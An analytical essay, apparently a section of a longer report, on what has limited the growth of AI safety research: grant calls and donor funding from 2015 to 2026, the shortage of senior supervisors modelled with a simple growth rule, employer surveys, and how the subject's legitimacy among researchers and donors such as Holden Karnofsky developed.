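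These findings don't rule out using money to redirect research. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. The study concerns people who already have a research record to protect. A student choosing a first topic has much less to give up, so the same money might go further on fellowships than on grants to professors.

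### Later calls

By 2022 one donor had enough money to test what happened when funding was plentiful. The FTX Future Fund, a new part of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's foundation, planned to give away at least $100 million that year. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund* that it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. The fund began with a three-week open call for projects to improve humanity's long-term future, and AI was one of about a dozen subjects.

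In June 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that the call had brought in more than 1,700 applications. The fund paid for 69 of them, or 4%, for about $27 million. Only 15 of the grants, worth $5 million in total, were for AI. The fund had hoped that technology entrepreneurs sympathetic to its aims would propose new projects, but hardly any did. Most of the applications it liked came from people already working on the subjects or involved in effective altruism.

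| Call | Applications | Funded | Share funded | Total | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2015 | about 300 | 37 | 12% | about $7m | $190,000 |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 (all subjects) | over 1,700 | 69 | 4% | about $27m | $390,000 |
| UK Alignment Project, 2025–26 | over 800 | 60 | about 7% | £27m | £450,000 |

The donor with the most money to spare accepted the smallest share of applicants, so rejection rates are a poor guide to whether a field is short of money. They depend heavily on how widely a funder advertises and how easy it is to apply. The FTX call is better evidence that money alone did not bring many new people into AI safety in 2022, at least within three weeks.

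The same fund had more success when it gave more than 100 people budgets of their own to distribute. By June these "regrantors" had made 60 AI grants worth $11 million. Most of their grants, across all subjects, went to projects that the fund believed it would not otherwise have heard about. Many were small sums for people learning the subject or changing career. So there were more people worth funding than the open call had found, but finding them required someone who knew them.

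OpenAI's own call, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, closed in February 2024. In partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, OpenAI offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship. Applicants needed no experience in alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), so the call could have shown how many newcomers money attracts. But OpenAI asked grantees only for a brief email each quarter and public results at the end, and no evaluation of the programme seems to be public.

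Open Philanthropy ran a better test of demand the following year. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) described the call for technical safety research as partly an experiment to measure demand for funding. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months and had more available if the applications were good enough. This flexibility removes one difficulty with the 2015 call, in which FLI could spend only a fixed budget.

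The applications were evidently good enough. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the call helped raise its giving for technical safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. If good proposals had been scarce, it could hardly have tripled its spending in a year without lowering its standards, so a lack of money probably did hold back technical research in 2024. But the extra money was not the only change. Coefficient Giving also sped up its approvals, and better AI systems had made safety experiments easier. It has not published an assessment of how many of the grants paid for work that would not otherwise have happened.

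Its chief executive describes the early years differently. In the same letter, he writes that the limits were a lack of talent and strategic clarity when the organisation began funding AI safety, but funding and talent by early 2025. Few people had a better view of the field in both periods. But a donor with billions to give will rarely think its own money is in short supply, whatever its applicants think.

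The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60 of them, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. New partners brought the total to £27 million. As in 2015, donors added to the original sum, and at least half of the second-stage applicants won a grant.

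Many of the winners came from outside the field, including mathematicians and economists, so they too may have relabelled existing work. One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for work on an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts an AI model during training) that Silverstein had already helped develop. The grant will also pay for tests of whether the method can steer training towards safer models. Those tests may well be new work, but it is too early to say what any of the 60 projects has achieved. The UK AI Security Institute had planned another round for the summer of 2026, but according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, it is now unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

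### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A sudden loss of money should be as informative as a sudden gift. FTX's Future Fund disappeared when FTX failed in November 2022. By June of that year, after about four months of work, the fund had made 76 AI grants worth $20 million. At that pace, it would have given about $60 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety in 2024, though the fund's AI category was broader.

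The headcount shows no slowdown, but it could easily have missed one, because figures exist only for 2022 and 2025. A bad year followed by two good ones would look the same as steady growth. The founding dates of the organisations counted in 2025 help a little. Of the technical groups, 14 date from 2022, 10 from 2023 and 15 from 2024. Of the non-technical groups, 4 date from 2022, 7 from 2023 and 11 from 2024. Fewer technical groups were founded in the year after the collapse, but a difference of four is too small to mean much, and a list drawn up in 2025 will have missed most of the groups that failed before then.

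Two other events also softened the effect of FTX's collapse or hid it. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Stern announced that Open Philanthropy would consider applications from organisations that had lost FTX money. ChatGPT also appeared within weeks, and it brought in governments and a great deal of new interest. One of the ten technical groups founded in 2023 was the British government's institute, which on the 2025 estimate has 50 technical staff, more than any other group on the list.

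The kind of grant that vanished may matter more than the amount. Across all subjects, 110 of the regrantors' 168 grants were for less than $50,000, and many of these paid for students' summer research or a few months of retraining. People who lost such a grant, or never got one, would not have appeared in a count of staff at established organisations in 2023. Any damage would have been a shortage of junior researchers a few years later, and by then far more people wanted to enter the field for other reasons. The collapse is therefore weak evidence either way. At most it suggests that no single donor was indispensable by 2022, provided another was ready to help.

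### The donor money of 2025 and 2026

The sums have since become much larger. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Giving from other donors is growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a public list of the field's donors, expects the advisory group Longview Philanthropy to direct $350 million in 2026, up from $60 million, and the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million, up from nothing.

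The bulletin's figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. These estimates are rough, and some money is counted twice. The Longview estimate, for example, is just double what the group had moved by June. But funding would still roughly triple in a year, and the field's headcount has never grown nearly that fast. If headcount grew by 40% in 2026, its average annual rate from 2022 to 2025, donors would be giving more than twice as much per person as the year before.

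Some of that money is going to existing groups in amounts that would once have funded the whole field. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which had about ten staff on the 2025 estimate. It also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving says it encourages grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries so that they can compete for talented people. Higher pay could mean that donors have more money than the field can use. It could also be what it takes to hire people away from AI companies, in which case the money is buying something the field needs. Salaries would be higher in either case, so it will take a later headcount to tell which explanation is right.

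Some of the committed money has also not yet been spent. Coefficient Giving's $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, covers three years, and Resolution has yet to hire most of the people its grant could pay for. Other money has not been committed at all. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient Giving team leader wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into the field over the next several years, but that each grantmaker Coefficient Giving failed to hire usually left millions sitting in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving had also closed an open call because headhunting founders for new organisations seemed a better use of staff time.

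A reader who sometimes recommends grants for another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. The reader named five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use, and asked why they were not fully funded if money was going unspent. The team leader replied that some wanted money from other donors for the sake of independence, others were waiting for a review, and some could do good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. The last reason implies that more money would still do some good at existing organisations, though less than Coefficient Giving hopes to achieve elsewhere.

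The two sides are describing different shortages. A research group can be short of money while its most likely donor has plenty, if the donor cannot assess the group quickly enough or expects to find a better use for the money. The group is then limited by money, while the field as a whole is limited by whatever keeps the donor from giving. Large unspent funds in 2026 are strong evidence against a lack of donors, but they do not show that every organisation has enough money.

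Coefficient Giving now wants people most of all, because it says there are already more promising projects than people to work on them. It has advertised for recruiters to find founders, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, and has started a programme, Project Tailwind, to persuade founders to set up new organisations. It also argues for spending heavily before those people arrive, because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than the same money two years later.

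## Senior researchers and the time it takes to train them

By 2026 the field's largest donor thought people were scarcer than money, even though thousands of people were trying to enter the field. One of the main routes is MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for about three months. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and 126 received offers. If the field is short of people, it must be short of a particular kind, usually suggested to be researchers senior enough to supervise the others.

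### What a supervisor supplies

A salary lets a beginner work on AI safety full time, but it doesn't help them choose what to work on. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which beginners do research in teams, at first let participants choose their own projects. One of its organisers says in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a set of conversations from about 2021, that people often chose badly. Mentors found many of the ideas uninteresting, and the camp had trouble getting mentors to come back, so the organisers decided that mentors would propose the projects. Similarly, in one group within MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects, and the fellows have about a week to try some before stating their preferences.

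Beginners also need someone to correct them. Evan Hubinger, who then trained newcomers at MIRI, said in the same interviews that a trainee needs a mental model of AI and its dangers, and that the easiest way to get one is to copy it from another person. He thought reading was not enough, because the trainee has to be able to prod the model and see how it responds. In a comment on Cotton-Barratt's *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), someone who had attended a MIRI workshop said they had promised to write up one of the ideas. They could explain it fairly easily at a party but got lost whenever they tried to write it down, and they concluded that much of what MIRI knew was folklore. When knowledge has to be passed on in person, each new pupil takes up time from the few people who have it.

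A supervisor can also vouch for a trainee. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and they gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves or to a recommendation from a safety researcher they trusted. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because professors routinely praise their students highly. MATS (2026) compared past applications to its fellowship with the ratings that mentors later gave, and the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Someone who has watched a beginner work for three months therefore knows things about them that an application doesn't show. Some interviewees thought even three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

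A supervisor with a research group can offer trainees a place to work, colleagues and perhaps a job afterwards. Hubinger thought the field needed a new organisation where people could work, because none of the existing ones could grow quickly.

### Shortages that are easy to confuse

Employers who complain of a lack of "talent" may mean a lack of recruits, of supervisors or of something else. Recruits do not look scarce in 2026. Mentors at MATS considered 804 applicants and put 189 on their ranked lists. Of those, 63 were put on a waiting list, so mentors were willing to take more people than the programme had places for.

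A lack of organisations is a related but separate problem. A mentor coordinator at AI Safety Camp said around 2021 that there was plenty of money for research but too few places to do it, and that it was hard to set up a new organisation without experienced people. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, says that founders, grantmakers and people who build up the field limit the field's growth, and doesn't mention mentors. Neither another supervisor nor a grant would have helped some large employers, which told MATS that they could have supervised more staff but that their own headcount rules prevented them from hiring.

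*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) also covers research managers, who keep projects moving and help junior staff without necessarily being outstanding researchers. Zurek had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on published material from MATS and Coefficient Giving, so her review does not independently confirm their claims. It is useful mainly because it treats each kind of job separately.

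Donors can also run short of people to judge grants. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why AI would be a priority that year. He described the commitment mainly in terms of senior staff time, which he called scarcer than money. He saw few grants that his staff could investigate and recommend quickly, and wasn't sure they would find any very large ones that year. His remark about time concerned only Open Philanthropy's own staff, and he believed that some existing organisations had substantial room for more funding.

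Ten years later, the same shortage exists on a larger scale. Zurek cites an estimate from a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. Funders and research teams compete for the same experienced people. One grantmaker told her that moving a senior safety specialist into grantmaking is often a net loss for the field, so donors tend to hire young people and let them learn. This seems to work fairly quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled, but nobody has reported training research supervisors that fast.

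### How fast supervisors can multiply

Supervisors come mostly from the people whom earlier supervisors trained, so their number can grow only so fast. Suppose each supervisor trains *k* people in *T* years, and a share *p* of those people become supervisors. Each supervisor then produces *kp* new ones, and the total is multiplied by 1 + *kp* every *T* years. Starting from *S*₀ supervisors, the number after *t* years is

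*S*(*t*) = *S*₀ × (1 + *kp*)^(*t*/*T*)

If each supervisor trains three people in five years, roughly the length of a doctorate, and one of the three becomes a supervisor, the number of supervisors doubles every five years, or grows by about 15% a year.

Adding *A* experienced people from outside the field brings all later growth forward by

*T* × ln(1 + *A*/*S*₀) / ln(1 + *kp*) years.

If eight established professors join a field with ten supervisors and work on AI safety full time, they save the field about 4.2 years. If they work on it half time, they count as four extra supervisors and save about 2.4 years.

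| People each supervisor trains in five years | Share who become supervisors | Time for the number to double | Time saved by eight full-time professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 5.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 3 | 1/5 | 7.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1/3 | 3.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 6 | 1/6 | 5.0 years | 4.2 years |

Outsiders save the field more time when it is slower to produce its own supervisors. The last row also shows that bigger classes don't help if each pupil's chance of becoming a supervisor falls in proportion.

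All these numbers are hypothetical, because nobody seems to have measured *k* or *p* for AI safety. Professors new to the subject may also need time before they can choose good safety problems for others. If that takes two years, the eight professors save 3.4 years instead of 4.2. Supervisors also leave, and if a fifth of them stop training people in each five-year period, the number of supervisors grows by 80% per period instead of doubling, and doubling takes 5.9 years. The rule also assumes that there are enough recruits and enough money to pay them.

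### What employers would have paid

If a shortage of senior people held back growth, organisations should have been willing to give up a lot of money for one more of them. 80,000 Hours, which advises people in effective altruism on their careers, tried to measure this. It surveyed 38 people, mostly senior staff at organisations in the movement, for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), and 37 for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). In 2018 it asked respondents to imagine that a typical recent hire could not work for anyone for three years, and to say how much money would make up for the loss. In 2017 it had asked nearly the same question, except that the person would have become available three years later.

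Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people at a meeting of leaders in the movement narrower questions. It asked what compensation an organisation would need for leaving a post empty, and for hiring its second-choice candidate instead of its first.

| Survey | Loss to be compensated | Junior hire: average (median) | Senior hire: average (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
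| 2017 | Recent hire available three years later | $1.3m ($250,000) | $8.2m ($1m) |
| 2018 | Recent hire unable to work for three years | $1.05m ($450,000) | $7.4m ($3m) |
| 2024 | Post left empty | $272,000 | $1.45m |
| 2024 | Second choice hired instead of first | $89,000 | $455,000 |

The early figures are far above any salary these organisations paid, but they are weak evidence of a shadow price. 80,000 Hours advised readers not to rely on them, explaining in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) that most respondents had thought about the question for only a couple of minutes. They may have forgotten that losing a hire also frees up the manager's time. The question was also about keeping someone the organisation had already found and trained, so the answers included the cost of finding and training a replacement. Finding an additional person might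 be worth much less. The 2024 averages are probably lower partly for this reason, though the respondents also differed.

80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) also discusses why organisations that valued a new employee at millions had together hired only about 30 to 50 people over the previous year. One explanation is that they could raise money easily, so they placed little value on another donation and wanted a huge sum in exchange for a person. 80,000 Hours regarded this as a flaw, because its readers could give to poorer organisations instead. If the explanation is right, a shortage of money was not holding back these organisations' growth. However, the survey covered mostly established organisations that already had donors, and it left out people who had never found funding.

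The ratio between the senior and junior figures is more reliable than the figures themselves, since anything that inflates both by the same proportion cancels out. In 2018 the median for a senior hire was nearly seven times that for a junior one. In 2024 it was four to five times, which Rethink Priorities thought was probably more than the difference in pay. So senior staff do seem to have been scarcer relative to their pay. But "senior" included directors of operations and chief executives as well as heads of research, and only about eight of the 37 respondents in 2018 came from organisations doing research on AI or existential risk.

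Respondents to the 2017 survey thought that doubling their funding would let them do 28% more good, and that doubling their quality-adjusted pool of applicants would let them do 49% more. Both figures are averages weighted by the size of the respondents' organisations. If one input had been a strict bottleneck, the figure for the other would have been close to zero. The answers suggest that people were the scarcer input but that money was useful too.

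80,000 Hours also asked those who felt most short of people why they did not pay more. One guessed that a 50% rise in salaries would bring in 10% more hires but raise total costs by 30%, since existing staff would need the same rise. Another said of qualified people that "they just don't really exist". A third thought that many others could eventually do the work, and that the real difficulty was learning to trust and train them. This last answer describes a shortage of supervisors, but the first two could equally describe a shortage of recruits.

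In 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism collected more detailed comments from 33 leaders and staff at various organisations. When asked what limited their organisations besides money and talent, they mentioned management and the capacity to take on new staff far more often than anything else. One wrote that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could offer better supervision and guidance on what to study, and two others named mentoring. These are the clearest statements of a supervisor shortage from that period, but they come from a few anonymous people, who may not all have worked on AI.

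At the end of 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism, judged that the effort to build an AI safety field connected to mainstream AI was short of talent and capacity more than of funds. He had in mind the new centre at Berkeley, the FLI grants and the safety teams forming at DeepMind and OpenAI. MIRI, by contrast, had developed a supply of potential researchers but had just missed its fundraising target, so he gave his own donation to MIRI. He thought this difference might make money, relative to labour, 5 to 20 times as useful there as in other technical safety work, though he was very unsure of the number. This is one informed person's judgement, but it suggests that different parts of the field were short of different things in the same year.

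### Fellowships and jobs in 2025 and 2026

The evidence for a shortage of supervisors is much stronger today. The people MATS interviewed said that many talented juniors were arriving but that technical organisations lacked senior staff to develop them. Even with enough money, each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well, so employers look for people who need hardly any supervision.

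80,000 Hours uses an invented example to show why scarce management time makes employers so selective. Suppose each employee takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time a year, and three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000. Subtracting the manager's time leaves $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the second but is worth five times as much to the employer. If managers became scarcer and the same time was worth $120,000, only the best candidate would be worth hiring. An employer can therefore turn away a capable beginner even when a donor would pay the salary.

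Santos and Hani treat strong competition for experienced people, alongside capable beginners who cannot find work, as a sign of a skills shortage. Recent estimates for AI safety fit this pattern. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026. The whole field had about 1,100 people in 2025, so if it grew by 40% in 2026, it would add about 440. Even if all the new jobs went to these fellows, at most about one in five fellows would be hired. The true odds are somewhat better, because some people attend more than one fellowship, and others already have jobs or go back to university. Fellows of the best-known programmes also do far better than average. MATS, for example, reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI safety.

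If senior researchers' time is scarce, the people and organizations that need the least of it should do best. Employers' preference for researchers who can work independently fits this, as does Coefficient Giving's large grant to Resolution, which is led by an established researcher. The rapid growth of fellowships for beginners is also consistent with this, because a fellowship takes much less of a supervisor's time than a job does. A fellow at MATS can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor for 10 to 12 weeks, while a junior employee may need guidance for years.

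Judging by the MATS fellowship's own figures, the number of mentors doesn't seem to be the only limit on its size. In summer 2025, MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and 115 people had applied to be mentors. In summer 2026, it had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of mentors rose by 75%, but the number of fellows rose by only 22%. At the 2025 ratio, 100 mentors would have had about 170 fellows. Mentors may have shared projects or taken fewer fellows each, and some of the people who applied to mentor in 2025 may have been too inexperienced. Still, MATS seems to find people willing to mentor for a summer. Senior researchers with room for another person on their permanent team are harder to find.

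### Whether the shortage is old

The present shortage may be recent, because the field's fast growth could have created it. Headcount rose from about 400 to about 1,100 between 2022 and 2025. If the number of supervisors doubles every five years, it would have risen by only about 50% over those three years, and the number of people per supervisor would have risen by about 80%. A field with enough supervisors in 2022 could therefore easily have run short by 2025.

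The direct evidence goes back only to 2016. Before then, there were few people to teach and little money to pay them, so another supervisor might have had nobody to supervise. It is also unclear who would have counted as senior. One interviewee in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* argued that senior people may not have better insight than juniors when a field has no agreed methods. That concern would have applied even more in 2010. An experienced computer scientist could have taught beginners how to run a research project, but would have known little more than they did about which safety problems mattered.

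In 2016, Open Philanthropy reviewed some of MIRI's work and compared the total to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Cotton-Barratt thought the comparison very unfair, because it is much easier to make quick progress on the details of an established field than to lay the groundwork for a new one. But he accepted that supervision might have made some of MIRI's writing clearer. If he is right, the early researchers lacked some of the help an ordinary supervisor could have given them, though perhaps not the most important part.

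However, an extra supervisor in 2010 could have mattered a great deal later, even if the field had little use for one at the time. Under the growth rule, one supervisor in 2010 leads to two in 2015, four in 2020 and eight in 2025. Even if a lack of recruits and salaries had limited this person to training one beginner in the first five years, there would still have been about five supervisors by 2025. This assumes that the trainees could find paid work in AI safety, which hardly anyone could in 2010.

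### Substitutes for supervision

The growth rule is too pessimistic if something else can do a supervisor's job. Teaching people in groups is the oldest substitute. Hubinger took on 14 people who had already completed an introductory course. For a few months, they did shared readings and summarised and extended a piece of existing research, while he talked to each of them for half an hour a week. He then halved the group and met each remaining person for an hour a week while they attempted an open problem. Each stage took seven hours of his week, because another organisation handled the interviews and logistics. MATS works similarly, and its research managers also meet most fellows weekly. One of its mentors, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, has worked with about 60 fellows.

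This is far more than three people in five years, so cohorts clearly raise *k*. Their effect on *p* is less certain. If one in 20 of Nanda's fellows eventually became a supervisor, he would have produced three, compared with one per supervisor every five years in the example. Mentoring may also make researchers better supervisors. MATS reported that its mentors in the winter of 2023–24 had improved their mentoring by 18% on average, though that figure is unlikely to be exact. Cohorts have probably shortened the doubling time, but a three-month fellowship provides less training than a doctorate, and most fellows will need more guidance afterwards.

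People who tried to teach themselves were less positive. Several of those interviewed around 2021 said that beginners did not know what to study or which of the many online posts to trust. But one who had left the field named money as the biggest barrier, and another former organiser thought beginners needed both direction and a way to pay their bills. An anonymous interviewee argued that the field should fund anyone with the aptitude who was willing to really try. This person estimated that there were about 200 alignment researchers at the time, so removing the worst 5% would save only ten salaries. This is a reasonable case for funding some people to work unsupervised, but the interviews include no results showing how many of them would produce anything useful. A reader who commented on the interviews thought that beginners who simply follow instructions never develop the new ideas that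 a young field needs, but that most of those told to think for themselves come up with nothing surprising either.

AI systems might affect the need for senior researchers more than either cohorts or self-teaching. MATS used language models to screen and score applications in 2026, which removed 1,399 of the 2,203 applicants before mentors had to consider them. The people MATS interviewed thought that AI was making senior research staff more valuable, because experienced engineers noticed when an AI system had designed code badly, while juniors often accepted it and someone had to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose research directions and manage AI systems.

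If senior researchers may get more done by directing AI systems than by training beginners, the field would produce more research in the short run but fewer new supervisors. But AI systems have become considerably better at research since the interviews in late 2025. If they can choose good problems and give reliable feedback, beginners may soon need much less of a senior researcher's time. In 2015, AI systems could do neither, and a beginner who wanted comments on a safety project had to find one of the few people able to give them.

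## Legitimacy: the subject's standing among researchers and donors

Universities and companies already employed many experienced AI researchers in 2014, but hardly any worked on safety. If a few dozen had taken up the subject, the field's shortage of supervisors would have been much smaller. They may have stayed away because they did not consider AI safety serious work, and their opinion may have discouraged donors who looked to them for guidance from funding it.

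### What legitimacy means

Most research on the legitimacy of organisations follows Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), which defines an organisation as legitimate if people generally regard its actions as desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of their society. Suchman and his co-authors later dropped "desirable" in *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) because the word invites confusion with status and reputation. Shoppers can accept an ordinary food company as legitimate without admiring it. AI safety could likewise have grown without becoming prestigious, provided researchers and donors considered it appropriate to work on or fund.

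A subject may lack legitimacy because people don't know about it or because they look down on it. The management scholars Aldrich and Fiol (1994), whose definitions appear in *Cognitive legitimacy*, distinguish people's knowledge of a new activity from the value that a society's norms and authorities place on it. A clear explanation may be enough to interest an AI researcher who has never heard of the alignment problem. A researcher who has heard of it and thinks it is science fiction is harder to win over, and may need to see respected colleagues take it seriously first.

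The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross have a theory of why those colleagues matter. It is about what they call scientific or intellectual movements, which are organised attempts to change what a field studies despite resistance from people already in it. MIRI's 2014 interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, lists the theory's four main propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with their field's direction. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to money, jobs and prestige, has places to meet recruits, and describes its ideas in terms that people in the field already care about. Established scholars are better placed to lead than most doctoral students because they have secure posts and can survive some damage to their reputations. The theory rests on case studies, which Frickel says cannot establish general patterns,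 so it gives a reason to expect that endorsements mattered in AI safety but doesn't show that they did.

Legitimacy is different from fame. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, ran the Singularity Summit, a conference that attracted well-known speakers and made a small profit. But Karnofsky (2011) told MIRI's staff in an interview that few of the impressive people loosely connected with them explicitly endorsed their mission. Fame can also do harm. In 2016 Karnofsky worried that alarming press coverage of AI would lead to premature regulation, and that researchers who opposed the regulation would become hostile to any discussion of the risks. Legitimacy is also different from being right. Frickel thinks it is largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science, because ideas succeed when their supporters build networks and alliances.

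Legitimacy can bring in money as well as recruits if donors take their lead from experts. In the earlier example, the field could pay about 12 researchers, supervise 18 and recruit 40. If a better reputation attracted only ten more recruits, the field would not grow, because it could not pay them. If it also led a donor to give another $950,000 a year, the field would grow to 18 researchers. Money would be the binding constraint in this case, but it would be short because of the subject's poor standing.

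### Researchers who stayed away

Two documents report that AI researchers avoided the subject for fear of what others would think. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* is Karnofsky's personal account from 2016. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of appearing unserious, and that they did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In its explanation of a 2016 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy put some of the blame on MIRI. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic writing about the alignment problem had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive, or unwilling to work on safety because they did not want to be associated with MIRI.

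Both reports are second-hand and give no names or numbers, so they show that some researchers felt this way but not how many. The closest thing to a survey is a set of conversations Open Philanthropy held in spring 2016. Karnofsky reports that his staff approached AI researchers they did not know well and made a particular effort to find critics. They asked for 35 conversations and had held 25 by May. About three-quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies.

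Open Philanthropy's staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the question, and those with a view generally supported Open Philanthropy's aims. Only a couple were highly sceptical, though a few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected of scepticism declined to talk. Even if all ten missing conversations had been with strong sceptics, sceptics would have made up only about a third of the 35 researchers.

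The sample is small, and people may be polite to a foundation that is about to give money to their field. The conversations also took place more than a year after the Puerto Rico conference, so they can't show what researchers would have said in 2010. But some earlier evidence points the same way. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the transcript of a phone call and some emails, the investor Jaan Tallinn said the AI developers he had spoken to were not necessarily aware of MIRI's concerns. Karnofsky's friends gave him a similar impression in 2014, when many of the points in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* seemed new to their colleagues.

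A researcher could also know about AI safety, have no fear of discussing it, and still see no reason to work on it. Suchman calls an activity pragmatically legitimate when it serves the interests of those judging it. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the culture and institutions of AI research gave people little incentive to engage with the risks. A young researcher needs papers that conferences will accept and senior colleagues will value. AI safety offered few of these in 2014, which is enough to explain why a young researcher would choose another topic, even without any stigma.

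### How one donor read the experts' silence

In 2007, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy later grew out of. Karnofsky met supporters of MIRI that year and found their ideas fascinating. In GiveWell (2010), a blog post from June of that year, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not think MIRI was a good use of a donor's money. Karnofsky, who would later head the field's largest donor, therefore accepted much of the argument almost five years before he made the subject a priority.

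Karnofsky's interview with MIRI's staff in February 2011 helps explain the delay. He said his own intuitions counted for little because he knew so little about AI research, so he looked at the views of people likely to know more. The famous ones mostly ignored MIRI, and the people he knew personally who seemed best placed to judge its arguments tended to disagree with them. He wanted endorsements from such people, or achievements that outsiders would recognise, such as patents and commercially useful inventions.

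His full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), followed in May 2012. He first argued that an extremely powerful AI system would probably cause a disaster even if its designers had done their best to give it good goals. He also thought MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of system, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, compares possible routes and shows the user the best one, but does not drive the car. He called software that acts on its own calculations an agent. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and thought MIRI was encouraging people to build agents.

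Karnofsky also doubted MIRI as an organisation. It had published little for the size of its staff, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He also counted its lack of impressive endorsements against it. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve MIRI's mission better than donating it, and suggested that people who cared about such risks put their money in a fund for future organisations. According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, the critique became the most-upvoted article ever on Less Wrong, the online forum where many of MIRI's supporters gathered.

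The 2016 account gives the missing endorsements a much larger role than they seem to have in the critique. Karnofsky had assumed that any important topic has a community of experts, and that if those experts did not support MIRI, the most likely reason was that they had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them. His main technical objection, the distinction between tools and agents, was his best guess at those counterarguments, so it was partly an attempt to explain the experts' silence. His 2011 interview records much the same reasoning, which makes it less likely that he tidied it up in hindsight.

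Bayes' rule shows how much depended on his assumption. Suppose he began by thinking it equally likely that experts did or did not have strong counterarguments. Suppose he also expected experts with counterarguments to stay silent 80% of the time, because MIRI was too small to be worth answering, and experts without them to stay silent only 20% of the time. Their silence would then make it four times as likely that they had counterarguments as that they didn't. But if most experts had never thought about the question, they would have been about 80% likely to stay silent in either case, and the odds would have remained even. These numbers are invented, but they show that silence is strong evidence of counterarguments only if the experts have considered the question.

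### *Superintelligence* and Puerto Rico

Karnofsky began to doubt the assumption before any prominent endorsement appeared. In January 2014 his staff started asking a few AI researchers for their views. In June, a month before Bostrom's book came out, he wrote that his best guess was that people were neglecting the problem even though there was a reasonable possibility that action would help. A handful of conversations had apparently helped shift his view, so a donor who distrusted the experts' silence could probably have investigated it with little effort some years earlier.

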